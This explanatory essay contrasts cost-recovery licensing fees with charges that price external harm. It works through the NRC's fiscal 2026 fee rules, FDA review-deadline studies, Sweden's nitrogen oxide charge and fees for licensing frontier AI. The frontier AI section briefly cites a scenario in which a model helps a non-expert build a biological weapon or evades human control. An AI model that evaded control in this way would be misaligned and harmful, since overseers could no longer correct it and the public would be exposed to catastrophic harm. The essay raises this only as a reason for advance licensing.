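# Cost-Recovery Licensing Fees and Charges That Price External Harm: Nuclear Power, Other Hazardous Industries and Frontier AI

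## What the two charges are and how to tell them apart

Governments charge hazardous industries for two different reasons. Some charges fund the regulator's staff, who read licence applications, write safety rules and inspect sites. Others make a firm pay for harm, or for a risk of harm, that would otherwise fall on people outside it. Both kinds have a long history in fields such as pollution control and nuclear power, and fees now also appear in laws, bills and proposals on the most capable AI systems. The two can be hard to tell apart because public bodies collect both and either may be called a "fee", but they are calculated differently and give a firm very different reasons to become safer.

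Take an imaginary chemical plant that operates under a licence, meaning a government permission without which the activity would be unlawful. Every year it receives two bills. One is for its inspectors' time: 1,000 hours at $300 an hour, or $300,000. The other is for the risk that the plant puts on its neighbours. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an explosion that would do $2 billion of damage outside the fence, and suppose the neighbours have no legal way to recover any of it from the company. The expected damage is $200,000 a year, and that is the amount of the risk bill. (Real accidents come in many sizes, which complicates the sum without changing the idea.)

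Suppose the company considers a better pressure valve, which would cost $60,000 a year and halve the chance of an explosion. The valve would take $100,000 off the risk bill, so the company buys it. If the company paid only the inspectors' bill, it might well not buy the valve. If the valve saved the inspectors 50 hours of work, for example, their bill would fall by only $15,000, and the company would have to give up $45,000 of profit to protect strangers.

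The $200,000 is an external cost, meaning harm that an activity does to other people and that those who carry it out do not pay for. Helbling (2010), in *What Are Externalities?*, gives the traditional example of pollution, which can lower the quality of life of a homeowner near a smokestack, raise health care costs and hurt tourism. The producer does not count these harms, so production costs society more than it costs the producer, and the producer produces too much. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that neighbours and polluter could in principle strike a bargain. Helbling's conditions for such a bargain are demanding, since they include clear property rights, low negotiating costs, no uncertainty and equal information on both sides. A hazardous plant has many neighbours, and they usually know far less than its owner about the condition of its equipment.

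A corrective charge is set equal to the external cost an activity imposes. Economists call it a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who suggested in 1920 that governments charge polluters a tax equal to the cost of the harm they do to others. The risk bill in the example is the simplest form of corrective charge, a probability multiplied by a loss.

A cost-recovery fee is a charge whose total depends on what the regulator spends. In the United States the general guidance is the Office of Management and Budget's *Circular No. A-25 Revised* (2017), whose text dates from 1993. It tells federal agencies to charge for "special benefits" that go to an identifiable recipient, and it lists a licence to carry on a specific business among them. The charge should recover the "full cost", which takes in salaries, overheads, research, the writing of standards, regulation and enforcement. That phrase is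 easy to misread. Full cost in the circular means full cost to the federal government, and a neighbour's burnt house is no part of it. (Agencies may charge a market price, and make a profit, when they lease or sell public property, but that is rent and belongs to neither of the two categories here.)

### Fines, damages and insurance premiums

Three other payments resemble these two. One is a fine, which punishes a breach of the rules. Living Economics' *Prices and Sanctions?*, a short teaching text, distinguishes a punishment for doing what is forbidden from a cost of doing what is permitted, and says many people see a parking ticket as a price for convenience but a drunk-driving fine as a true sanction. The imaginary plant owes its $200,000 even if it runs exactly as its licence requires, and the government is content to let it keep running as long as the owner finds it worth the money.

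American courts have had to draw a similar line. In 2012 the Supreme Court considered a payment that the Affordable Care Act required of people without health insurance. According to the Congressional Research Service's *NFIB v. Sebelius*, the Court declined to treat it as a regulatory penalty because it did not amount to a prohibition, did not depend on a guilty state of mind, and was collected by the ordinary tax collector. Congress plainly wanted the payment to change behaviour, but that did not make it a penalty, since taxes often have that purpose.

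A company pays damages to victims after an accident, based on the harm that occurred, but it pays the corrective charge every year, even when there is no accident. If victims could always recover their whole loss, the company would already expect to pay an average of $200,000 a year in damages, and no external cost would be left to charge for. The corrective charge therefore covers only the harm that would go uncompensated because the law caps the company's liability or its assets run out.

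A risk-priced premium is a payment for insurance or indemnity that rises and falls with the payer's own expected losses. Suppose the law changes so that the company is liable for the first $300 million of an explosion, and it insures that amount. A premium that just covers expected claims is $30,000 a year, before the insurer adds its costs and profit. The remaining $1.7 billion is still external, and a corrective charge on it would be $170,000. The valve still saves the company $100,000, now split into $15,000 on the premium and $85,000 on the charge, but the company gets the premium saving only if the insurer can see the valve. Helbling mentions this difficulty, which economists call moral hazard. The insured firm can affect what its insurer will owe, and the insurer may be unable to tell.

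### Four questions to ask of any charge

A fee schedule rarely includes a statement of whether its charges are meant to recover costs or to price external harm, so one has to infer the purpose from how the amounts are set. Four questions are the most useful for this.

| Question | Cost-recovery fee | Corrective charge | Risk-priced premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| What fixes the total collected? | The regulator's spending | The harm that payers impose on others and do not pay for | The claims the insurer expects, plus its costs and profit |
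| What fixes each payer's share? | A rule for dividing the cost, such as staff hours, assets or revenue | The payer's own contribution to the harm | The payer's own expected losses, up to the limit of cover |
| Does the bill fall when the payer becomes safer, and by how much? | By the regulator's saved work at most, and often not at all | By the whole fall in expected harm to others | By the fall in expected claims, if the insurer can observe it |
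| What would count as an error in the amount? | Collecting more or less than the regulator spent | Misjudging the harm | Misjudging the claims |

Real fees do not always fit the table neatly, including in how their totals are set. GAO's *Federal User Fees* (2015), a study by the audit office of the US Congress, compared ten fees that six federal regulators charge. Congress sets the total for the Securities and Exchange Commission through the agency's yearly appropriation, while the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, sets its own. For the tobacco fee of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Congress wrote the yearly totals into statute. The fee is the only source of money for the agency's tobacco centre, so the total determines the centre's size at least as much as it reflects the centre's costs. The fee is still a charge for the cost of regulating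 tobacco, not the cost of smoking.

Falling revenue also means something different under each charge. If every plant in an industry becomes safer, a corrective charge brings in less, which is a sign that it has worked. For a regulator funded by fees, a drop in revenue is a problem because, as GAO points out, the costs of such a programme do not necessarily fall in proportion.

A payer's share depends on the charge base, which is the quantity the regulator uses to calculate it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission bills licensing and inspection work by the hour. Banks pay the Comptroller partly according to their assets, regardless of how long examiners spend on them, and stock exchanges pay according to the value of securities sold. Fees can also depend on ability to pay. The Environmental Protection Agency may give a small engine maker a discount if the full certification fee would exceed 1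 percent of the projected retail value of the engines the certificate covers. These are sensible ways to divide a bill, but none of them measures danger directly. A base such as size may correlate with danger, since a bank with twice the assets could do more damage if it failed, but that bank could also be much less likely to fail.

The question about safety needs its second half because an hourly fee also falls when a plant gives its inspectors less to do, so a yes or no alone would group it with corrective charges. In the example, the fee fell by $15,000 while expected harm fell by $100,000. Under a pro rata assessment, where the regulator divides its costs among the firms it oversees by a stated rule, the fee may not fall at all. If ten plants share a $3 million budget equally and one of them halves its risk, it still owes $300,000. If all ten halved their risk, they would still owe $3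 million between them unless the regulator's budget also fell.

Errors in the amount are perhaps the most telling sign of which kind of charge it is, because they show what the amount was supposed to match. The federal courts charge for online access to case documents through a system called PACER. The Congressional Research Service's *Economics of Federal User Fees* reports that the courts collect more than the system needs and spend the surplus on other court improvements. For a cost-recovery fee, that surplus is an overcharge, and anyone can find it by comparing the fees collected with the system's costs. A 2025 Supreme Court ruling applied similar logic to a programme, the Universal Service Fund, which charges telecommunications carriers a levy to subsidise access to their services. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Supreme Court Preserves Federal Universal Service Program* (2025) summarises the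 ruling as finding that the instruction to collect "sufficient" contributions set a maximum as well as a minimum.

A corrective charge can be set correctly and still raise more than the regulator's budget. It is set wrongly if the estimate of harm is wrong, and an audit of the regulator's books won't reveal that. Fuel taxes show how hard harm is to estimate. Fuel use is a rough measure of pollution and road wear, but vehicles differ widely in what they emit, heavy ones may do disproportionate damage to roads, and congestion depends on the place and time of day. The Congressional Research Service cites one analysis in which fuel taxes addressed less than a third of the efficiency losses from vehicle air pollution.

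### Two tests that fail

Only a charge's rate, and the reasoning behind it, can show whether it recovers costs or prices harm. Its name follows budget conventions and legislative drafting, which have little to do with how the rate was set. For example, a 2009 law imposed a charge, originally $10, on most air travellers from countries in the US visa-waiver programme, to fund tourism marketing. The Congressional Research Service observes that the charge gives these travellers no special benefit, and that the budget nevertheless does not class it as a tax. Fuel taxes are a better example because one name covers both kinds of charge. The Office of Management and Budget treats a gasoline tax that finances highways as a substitute for a user charge, a way to make drivers pay for the roads they use. The Congressional Research Service treats the same sort of tax as a possible price on pollution.

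A charge's name matters for some legal questions, but it doesn't show whether the charge tracks budgets or harm. In the health insurance case, the statute called the payment a "penalty". The Supreme Court held that this label did not determine whether the payment was a tax under the Constitution, but did determine whether it fell under the Anti-Injunction Act, which makes taxpayers pay first and sue for a refund later. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the universal service case, the difference between a tax and a fee was irrelevant to whether Congress had delegated too much power.

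Where the revenue goes does not distinguish the two charges either. Under the federal circular, user charges go to the general fund of the Treasury unless a statute provides otherwise, so an agency can bill for its full costs and never receive the proceeds. A corrective charge works however the government spends the revenue, because the plant's manager compares the price of the valve with the reduction in the bill, and that comparison is the same whether the $200,000 pays for a school or for inspectors' salaries. (A full rebate to each payer would be an exception, since the valve would then save nothing.) A government could even fund its regulator entirely from a corrective charge. The risk is that safer plants would leave the regulator short of money and someone would raise the rate to fill the gap. The budget would then determine the total, and the charge would have become a cost-recovery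 fee even if its name stayed the same.

### Frontier AI and the case for a licence

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, count five to ten such firms in the United States. Several laws set the threshold at more than 10^26 computing operations in training, which Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a poor measure of danger, partly because newer models also gain ability from the computation they use when they answer. Legislators are concerned with rare but very large harms. SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered "critical harms" such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, describe how such harm might occur, for example if a model helps a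 non-expert make a biological weapon or evades human control. They argue that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and that a released model is hard to contain. Penalties apply only after a developer has broken a rule, whereas a licence lets the government check a model beforehand, as it does with medicines. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues would reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities, and they suggest that it might have to cover training as well as release, because a model could be stolen before release and developers already use models internally by then. These are reasons to require permission in advance, but they don't settle how much a developer should pay for it, or whether the payment should cover the examiners' time, the chance of a catastrophe, or both.

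## How the Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers its costs

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects civilian nuclear reactors in the United States, along with fuel factories and about 2,200 users of radioactive material, such as industrial radiographers. The companies it oversees pay for most of its budget. The NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026), a final rule of June 16, 2026, set the charges for the fiscal year that ended on September 30, 2026. They are about as clear a case of cost recovery as exists in a hazardous industry, because the NRC calculates them starting from its budget and uses no estimate of accident damage.

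### The laws behind the fees

The Independent Offices Appropriation Act of 1952 encourages federal agencies to charge identifiable recipients for the services they receive. An applicant for a licence review is such a recipient, but much of the NRC's work has none, such as funding research on how materials degrade inside reactors and writing rules that apply to every plant. The Omnibus Budget Reconciliation Act of 1990 required the NRC to recover roughly its whole budget, with annual charges on licensees covering whatever the service fees did not. Congress later lowered the target to about 90 percent.

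The Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act of 2019 (NEIMA) now requires the NRC to recover through fees about 100 percent of its budget, as far as practicable, after subtracting the cost of activities that Congress chose not to charge for. It also limits the annual fee for an operating reactor to the 2015 fee adjusted for inflation, again as far as practicable. NRC (2026) puts that limit at $6.537 million for 2026, which is $983,000 more than the fee the NRC charged.

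Two later measures favour applicants. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 added to the list of exclusions and gave developers of advanced reactors a lower hourly rate. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, called for fixed deadlines for the NRC's decisions, enforced by fixed caps on service fees.

### From the budget to a reactor's bill

Congress gave the NRC $971.5 million for fiscal 2026. General taxpayers cover the excluded activities, which came to $152.6 million. Half of that is what the NRC calls fee relief. This includes $13.7 million for nonprofit educational institutions, which are exempt from fees, and $10.4 million to make up for discounts to small businesses and other small licensees. The other half pays for activities such as international work, homeland security and preparing to regulate advanced reactors.

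The remainder was $818.9 million, or $818.8 million after a small adjustment for invoices that licensees pay in a different year. The NRC must first charge service fees, under Part 170 of its regulations, for work on a particular applicant or licensee, such as reviewing an application or inspecting a plant. It expected these fees to bring in $188.2 million. It collects the rest, $630.6 million or 77 percent of the total, through annual fees under Part 171.

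| Step (millions of dollars, fiscal 2026) | Whole agency | Operating power reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Budget, or costs assigned to the class | 971.5 | 682.4 |
| Less excluded activities | −152.6 | already removed |
| Less expected service fees (Part 170) | −188.2 | −158.6 |
| Plus shared transport and waste costs | already included | +3.9 |
| Billing adjustment | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Annual fees to collect (Part 171) | 630.6 | 527.6 |

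The NRC calculates service fees for reactors mostly by multiplying staff hours by an hourly rate. The standard rate is $337, which is $788.9 million of costs divided by 2,343,090 hours of direct work. About $154 of the $337 covers pay and benefits for the staff who do that work. Roughly $49 covers supervisors, assistants, travel and similar support, and $133 covers running the agency as a whole, including its rent, computers and inspector general. The NRC generally bills contractors' charges separately.

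The rate rose 6 percent from $318 a year earlier, even though the costs that go into it fell by 3.3 percent. It rose mainly because the agency expected to have about 121 fewer direct staff, most of whom had resigned, and so had fewer hours over which to spread its overheads. A plant therefore paid more for an hour of inspection even if nothing about the plant had changed.

Applicants for advanced reactors pay a discounted rate of $154 an hour. The rate is lower because Congress left overheads out of the formula, so the NRC divides only the pay and benefits of its direct reactor-safety staff by their hours. The discount is not a reward for safety. One commenter on the rule worried that existing licensees would pay for the discount. The NRC replied that the omitted overheads count as an excluded activity, so taxpayers pay for them.

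The NRC sets annual fees by assigning costs to classes of licensee and dividing each class's total among its members. The total for operating power reactors was $527.6 million, which the NRC divided equally among 95 reactors, charging each $5,554,000. Reactors also owe $325,000 each towards regulating spent fuel storage and decommissioning, which brings the annual fee to $5,879,000 per reactor.

An equal split means that a reactor near a big city pays the same as one in open country, and that a careful operator pays the same as a careless one. The design makes no difference either, although the NRC's *FY 2026 Proposed Fee Rule Work Papers* list reactors from four different suppliers. (Small modular reactors would pay according to their thermal power, but none is operating yet.)

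The division follows hazard more closely in some other classes. Eight fuel facilities share $23.0 million according to scores for the regulatory effort their processes require, and the NRC says these scores reflect the risk significance of the material and the activity. The two plants that handle highly enriched uranium, which can be used in weapons, have 88 of the class's 189 safety points and 91 of its 164 safeguards points, which cover protection of the material against theft or diversion. Each pays $5,827,000, almost three times as much as a factory that makes low-enriched fuel. But the points only divide a fixed sum, so if one of these plants lost half its points, its fee would fall and the other seven facilities would make up the difference.

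The NRC has also considered charging materials licensees according to how much radioactivity they possess, a rough measure of danger. Its aim was to ease the burden of fees on small licensees, and it concluded that a maximum fee for them was "the most appropriate and effective option."

### When some reactors close

If ten of the 95 reactors shut down permanently, the annual fee for each of the other 85 would probably rise, because research on steam generators or an emergency response system costs about the same for 85 reactors as for 95. The fee would stay the same if the costs it covers fell in proportion to the number of reactors, by $55.5 million. If they fell by only $20 million, the NRC would have to collect $507.6 million from 85 reactors, or about $5,972,000 each, which is $418,000 more than before.

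None of the remaining reactors has become riskier. The total risk to the country has fallen, by roughly a tenth if the reactors were alike and the spent fuel left at the closed sites is ignored. A corrective charge on reactor accidents would have left the remaining reactors' bills unchanged and collected less in total.

If shared costs did not fall at all, the fee would pass NEIMA's limit of $6.537 million once 15 reactors had closed. The NRC would then have to spend less or taxpayers would have to contribute more, unless the agency argued that staying under the limit was no longer practicable.

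Similarly, annual fees rose in 2026 for every category of radioactive material user. Connecticut took over the licensing of its own users at the end of fiscal 2025, which left the NRC with about 2,200 licensees in this class, down from about 2,300. The amount to collect from the class still rose slightly, from $46.7 million to $47.3 million. The standard fee for an industrial radiographer, who uses radioactive sources to look for flaws in things like welds, went from $31,700 to $34,300. The NRC attributes the increases mainly to the loss of Connecticut's licensees and higher transport costs.

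Conversely, adding an operating reactor lowers the fee for all the others, even though it adds to the total risk of an accident. The Palisades plant in Michigan returned to the operating class after its owner had shut it down, which raised the count from 94 to 95. If the same $527.6 million had been divided among 94 reactors, each would have paid about $59,000 more.

Closures also reduce service fees, because the NRC bills closed plants for less work. Reuters Events' *NRC fees stifle innovation, say operators, analysts* reported that the agency expected lower hourly billing in fiscal 2021 partly because Indian Point 3 and Duane Arnold had shut. That year the NRC planned to collect $185.9 million in service fees and $522.9 million in annual fees. By 2026 planned service fees had barely changed, while planned annual fees were 21 percent higher, before adjusting for inflation. Nearly all of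 the growth in what licensees pay has therefore come from annual fees, the part of the bill they have the least control over.

### Caps on the cost of a review

A company that pays by the hour does not know what a review will cost until it is over. GAO found in 2020 that only one of the NRC offices it spoke to had a policy on when to update licensees on the progress of a regulatory action, and it linked such gaps to higher-than-expected bills.

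The NRC's fixed caps, which took effect on October 1, 2026, are meant to solve this problem. For a combined licence, which allows a company both to build and to operate a reactor, the cap is $30,145,000, or $14,590,000 for an advanced reactor, if the application relies on no earlier approvals. Both figures equal the charge for 85,000 staff hours plus $1.5 million for contractors. Like the fee it limits, the cap is therefore based on the regulator's workload. The NRC estimated that workload from past reviews, leaving out unusual cases and allowing for the efficiencies it expects. Some commenters complained that a microreactor and a large conventional reactor fall under the same cap. The agency answered that it will set a lower, "tailored" cap where an application needs less work.

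The NRC can raise a cap only for "applicant failure". This means an action or omission that a diligent applicant could have controlled, that the NRC did not cause, and that leads to substantial delay or a significant increase in work. A government shutdown would not count. The caps apply only to requests that end in a final safety evaluation, so they do not limit what a plant pays for routine inspections or for advice before it applies.

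The NRC has promised that if a review costs more than the cap and the applicant is not to blame, neither the applicant nor other licensees will pay the excess. It has been less direct about who will pay, but it points out that NEIMA requires full recovery only as far as practicable and lets the Commission designate activities for fee relief. Taxpayers would presumably pay, although the NRC says an overrun is unlikely.

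The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a think tank that promotes advanced reactors, objected that Congress had not authorised any of this. It noted that the ADVANCE Act provides explicit funding for its fee relief, subject to appropriations, and that NEIMA caps operating reactors' annual fees but not service fees. Other commenters feared that NRC staff would avoid work that might take fees over a cap, or that applicants would have a reason to prolong their dealings with staff. The NRC rejected the legal and practical objections. It expects the caps to encourage its staff to find the most important safety issues early. The caps are too new to know which prediction is right.

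### What a safer plant saves

Making a plant safer does not lower a reactor operator's annual fee. It can reduce inspection time, because the NRC inspects plants more when they perform poorly. The NRC judges performance through its Reactor Oversight Process, the subject of GAO's *Nuclear Power* (2025). Every plant still gets a basic programme of inspections, so an operator that already performs well can reduce its inspection time only slightly.

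The NRC's work papers show that the agency budgeted for the equivalent of 304 full-time staff to inspect operating reactors, or roughly 4,700 hours per reactor. At the standard rate, that would come to about $1.6 million per reactor if the agency could bill every hour. If better maintenance reduced one plant's inspections by 500 hours, the plant would save $168,500. If the NRC's budget stayed the same, the agency would have to recover that money through annual fees, but 95 reactors would share the cost, and the plant's own share would be less than $1,800.

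If all 95 plants made the same improvement, service fees would fall by $16 million, but annual fees would rise by the same amount, so no operator would pay less in total until the NRC cut its own spending.

The 2026 accounts show a similar pattern, though the changes had little to do with safety. Expected service fees from the reactor class fell by $15.5 million because staff had become quicker at reviewing licence renewals, a large design review had ended, and a government shutdown had interrupted billable work. The costs assigned to the class rose by $13.5 million, mostly for computer systems, research and an office relocation. The annual fee rose by $235,000 per reactor, of which about $163,000 corresponds to the fall in service fees.

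Inspection hours are also a poor measure of danger. An operator saves the same $168,500 whether it has halved the chance of a meltdown or organised its records so that inspectors finish sooner. The NRC also does not charge users of radioactive material for some of the inspections that suspected wrongdoing is most likely to prompt. Their fee schedule exempts non-routine inspections that follow a third party's allegation and inspections that result from the NRC's own formal investigations.

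A safety improvement can even raise the bill. Some changes to a reactor require an amendment to its licence, and the operator pays for the review. The cap for an ordinary amendment at an operating reactor is $2,185,000. Most reviews should cost much less than that, but the operator pays the fee because it has created work for the regulator, even if the change makes the plant safer. (Its insurance may become cheaper, but that is a separate payment.)

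### Does a regulator favour the companies that pay it?

Critics of fee funding worry that a regulator will be lenient with the companies that pay its salaries. This is a form of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. The NRC depends heavily on one industry, since operating power reactors provide about 84 percent of its fees. A company with 20 reactors would pay roughly $118 million in annual fees, a seventh of the agency's total fee revenue. If that company closed its plants, the NRC would have to raise other licensees' fees or shrink.

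This criticism has good answers, at least for the NRC's system. Congress sets the agency's budget each year, and the agency gains nothing by billing more hours, because higher service fees only reduce the annual fees. An operator cannot withhold its fee after a harsh inspection or move its reactor to a more lenient regulator. Applicants pay for staff time whether or not the NRC approves their reactor. Funding the agency from taxes would not free it from industry influence, since companies can lobby Congress for a weaker regulator under either system.

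These replies do not fully answer the worry. Fees give licensees a direct interest in how much the regulator spends. The NRC received ten submissions on its 2026 fee proposal, and several comments raised concerns about the size of its budget. Several commenters also asked it to use money left over from earlier years to lower annual fees, which the NRC said it could not do without direction from Congress. A smaller budget might make the agency more efficient or might leave it with too few inspectors, and licensees would pay less in both cases. This pressure on the budget seems more likely to weaken regulation than an inspector ignoring a cracked pipe to protect his salary.

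### Evidence from drug reviews

Any of this would be very hard to test on reactors, because there are only 95 and serious accidents are rare. Researchers have learned more from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves dozens of new drugs in a typical year. Since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the FDA, and in return the agency has worked to deadlines for its reviews.

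Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drug approvals bunched in the weeks just before review deadlines. The odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline as for drugs approved at other times (95 percent confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8). The odds of a later black-box warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label, were 4.4 times as high (1.2 to 20.5). The intervals are very wide because few drugs have these problems, and FDA officials disputed the underlying data in the same journal.

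In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) again found that approvals clustered before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more safety problems afterwards. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested to them that deadlines may cut short discussion late in a review.

Neither study tests the effect of fees. The fee system covered both the drugs approved just before a deadline and those approved well ahead of one, so it cannot explain the difference between them. The difference might come from the deadlines or from the drugs themselves, since a drug with a doubtful safety record takes longer to judge and so is more likely to still be under review as the deadline approaches.

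Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, provide some evidence that haste matters even without a formal deadline. They found that drug approvals in several countries surge in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays, and that drugs approved at those times have more adverse effects. Regulators seem to hurry to finish pending reviews at these times, which have no connection with industry payments.

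Isolating the effect of fees requires comparing agencies or periods that differ in who pays but not in how quickly they must decide. Comparing the FDA before and after 1992 does not achieve this, because fees, additional reviewers and deadlines all arrived together. Congress's audit office made that comparison in 2002 and found that 3.10 percent of new drugs approved between 1985 and 1992 had later been withdrawn for safety reasons, against 3.47 percent of those approved between 1993 and 2000. The numbers were so small that a single withdrawal could account for the difference. There is no sign in these figures that the combined changes made approvals much more dangerous, but a moderate effect could easily go undetected, and the effect of the fees cannot be separated from that of the reviewers and deadlines.

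The drug studies have little bearing on the NRC's hourly fees but more on its new caps. Under uncapped hourly billing, the agency could charge for extra time on a difficult application. Once a review reaches its cap, the agency cannot charge for further hours unless the applicant is at fault. The NRC also plans to set fixed deadlines in a later rule, and the executive order mentions periods of 12 and 18 months. If it does, it will stop charging service fees when a deadline passes, even if the review is still below its cap, again unless the applicant is at fault. The NRC has said it would keep working on a late review until it was finished. The FDA results are a reason to check whether NRC reviewers do so, or whether approvals start to bunch just before the deadlines.

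## How a charge that prices external harm is set

The NRC starts from its own budget and works down to a reactor's bill. A government that wants to price external harm has to start from the harm, and it needs some reason to think that charging for it will leave the country better off. Most economists still rely on the argument that Pigou, in *The Economics of Welfare*, made about a century ago. It runs roughly as follows:

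- The owner of a business cares about what an investment earns for him, and not about what it does for everyone else.
- A country gets the most from its resources when the last pound invested in each use brings society the same return. If the last pound did more good in farming than in brewing, moving it to farming would raise the total.
- Some businesses harm people who are neither their customers nor their suppliers, and those people have no practical way to obtain compensation.
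- Owners who ignore that harm put too much money into the businesses that cause it.
- A business and its customers won't correct this by rewriting their contract, because the people who suffer are not parties to it.
- The state can therefore raise the total by discouraging such investment, most obviously with a tax.

Pigou's examples include rabbits from a landowner's game preserve overrunning neighbouring fields, and factory smoke that makes townspeople do more washing and use more artificial light. Another is the drinks trade, which creates work for police and prisons. He thought the special taxes that nearly all countries put on alcohol applied his principle.

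The earlier steps don't fully support the last one. They imply that some tax would help, but not how large it should be, and a tax that is much too large could do more damage than the smoke.

### The formula for accident risk

A factory chimney does harm every day. A plant that might explode does none in most years, so the charge has to rest on expected harm. Suppose a firm spends *x* a year on precaution, and the yearly probability of an accident is *p*(*x*), which falls as *x* rises. An accident does harm *H* to outsiders. The firm can pay at most *A*, because of a legal cap or because its assets run out, and suppose the courts make it pay all of that. The uncompensated harm is *H* − *A*, and the corrective charge is

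*p*(*x*) × (*H* − *A*).

Each year the firm then bears the cost of its precautions, the damages it expects to pay and the charge:

*x* + *p*(*x*)*A* + *p*(*x*)(*H* − *A*) = *x* + *p*(*x*)*H*.

The right-hand side is the full social cost of the risk, meaning the cost of the precautions plus all the expected harm, whoever suffers it. A firm that minimises its own costs therefore minimises society's costs too. It keeps adding precautions until the last dollar spent reduces expected harm by one dollar, or −*p*′(*x*)*H* = 1. Under liability alone it stops earlier, when the last dollar reduces its expected damages by one dollar. If *H* is ten times *A*, that last dollar reduces expected harm by ten dollars.

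With a fixed fee *F*, the firm minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*A* + *F*. The fee is the same at every level of precaution, so however large it is, it does not affect the firm's choice of *x*.

Suppose an accident would do $100 billion of harm and the firm has $10 billion of assets. For $20 million a year, the firm could cut the yearly probability of the accident from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. Expected harm would fall from $100 million to $50 million a year, so the precaution would save society much more than it costs.

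| Yearly cost to the firm (millions of dollars) | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Does the firm act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | 10 | 20 + 5 = 25 | No |
| Liability and a fixed fee of 30 | 10 + 30 = 40 | 20 + 5 + 30 = 55 | No |
| Liability and the corrective charge | 10 + 90 = 100 | 20 + 5 + 45 = 70 | Yes |

Under liability alone, the precaution saves the firm $5 million, which is not enough to justify its $20 million cost. The fixed fee doesn't change the decision, because the firm pays the same $30 million with or without the precaution. With a charge on the uncompensated $90 billion, the precaution saves another $45 million, bringing the total to $50 million, so the firm has reason to take it.

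The firm in this example could never pay $90 billion, but it can pay $90 million a year. Shavell (2010) points out this advantage of a tax over liability in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*. Because the tax depends on expected harm, a firm can often pay it in full even when it could not pay for the accident.

### Whether to be careful and whether to operate

A charge can affect both how carefully a firm operates and whether it operates at all. Suppose the plant earns $80 million a year before it pays for precautions, damages or any charge. Under liability alone, it stays open without the precaution because its expected damages are only $10 million. But it causes an average of $100 million of harm a year, so the country would be $20 million better off if it closed. Under the corrective charge, the owner buys the precaution, pays $70 million in all and keeps $10 million, and the plant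 is now worth having.

Now suppose the government charges every plant according to the industry's average risk. If all the plants are like this one and none has bought the precaution, each owes $90 million. The owner's total costs are $100 million without the precaution and $115 million with it, so the plant closes. Closing it is better for the country than leaving it open without the precaution, but the country loses a plant that would have been worth $10 million a year with the precaution.

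Recalculating the average every year would not help much. In an industry of ten plants, one owner who bought the precaution would lower each owner's charge, including his own, by $4.5 million. He would also save $5 million on damages, but his total saving of $9.5 million would be less than half of what he spent. All ten owners would gain if they all bought the precaution, but none has a reason to buy it alone.

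Shavell shows this more generally with a model of activities such as shipping oil. A tax that depends only on how much oil a ship carries gives the owner no reason to train the crew, hire a pilot boat or install sonar. The best such tax equals the harm that careless ships do, and it leads to the right amount of shipping given that the industry is careless. If ships differ in risk for reasons their owners don't control, a tax based on the average risk makes the safer ones carry too little oil and the more dangerous ones too much.

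### Sweden's charge on nitrogen oxides

Nitrogen oxides form when fuel burns, and they damage lungs and acidify lakes. Since 1992 Sweden has charged large combustion plants, such as power stations and waste incinerators, for every kilogram of nitrogen oxides they emit. The rate was 40 kronor until 2008 and has been 50 since.

Sweden returns nearly all the money to the plants that pay it, in proportion to the useful energy they produce. According to the Swedish Environmental Protection Agency's *Kväveoxidavgiften* (2025), 288 plants owed about 573 million kronor for 2024 and the refund was 8.61 kronor per megawatt-hour. Take two plants that each produced 100,000 megawatt-hours. One that emitted 0.13 kilograms per megawatt-hour would have paid 650,000 kronor, received 861,000 and come out 211,000 ahead. One that emitted 0.32 kilograms would have lost 739,000. (The agency kept about 11 million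 kronor for its administrative costs, so there is a small cost-recovery fee inside the corrective charge.)

This kind of refund leaves the incentive almost intact, because a plant that cuts its emissions by a kilogram saves 50 kronor and loses only its small share of the resulting drop in the total refund. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner (2009), in *Innovation Effects of the Swedish NOx Charge*, report that no owner had ever produced more than 12 percent of the total energy in a year, so even the largest would have kept at least 88 percent of the saving.

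Emissions per unit of energy fell by 40 percent in the first three years. They went from 407 kilograms per gigawatt-hour in 1992 to 205 in 2007 and 176 in 2024, a total drop of about 57 percent. The Swedish agency says progress has stalled since the 2010s. Total emissions from the regulated plants stayed at about 15,000 tons a year until 2007, because energy output rose by 77 percent as the scheme took in smaller plants. In 2024 they were about 11,500 tons.

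The charge may not have caused all of these reductions. The plants also had individual emission limits, which the government had introduced in 1988 and soon found too weak to reach its targets. The charge also came with a duty to measure emissions continuously, which may itself have helped. About a third of the early reductions cost little or nothing because they came from adjusting the combustion process, which is hard to do without measuring the gas. Emissions from industrial processes, which Sweden does not charge for, have fallen by only about 18 percent since 1990, while emissions from industrial combustion have halved. The Swedish agency attributes the difference to the lack of a similar incentive for process emissions. But these come mostly from the recovery boilers of pulp mills, which may be harder to clean up. The government announced in 2024 that it would extend the charge to them,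 which would be a better test of its effect.

The charge probably reduced emissions substantially, since they fell quickly once it began. It also seems to have been worth the cost. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner cite an estimate of 25 to 40 kronor for each kilogram avoided in the first five years, including the costs of monitoring and of increases in other pollutants. That is no more than the 40-kronor charge, so the policy's benefits at least covered its costs if each kilogram did at least 40 kronor of damage.

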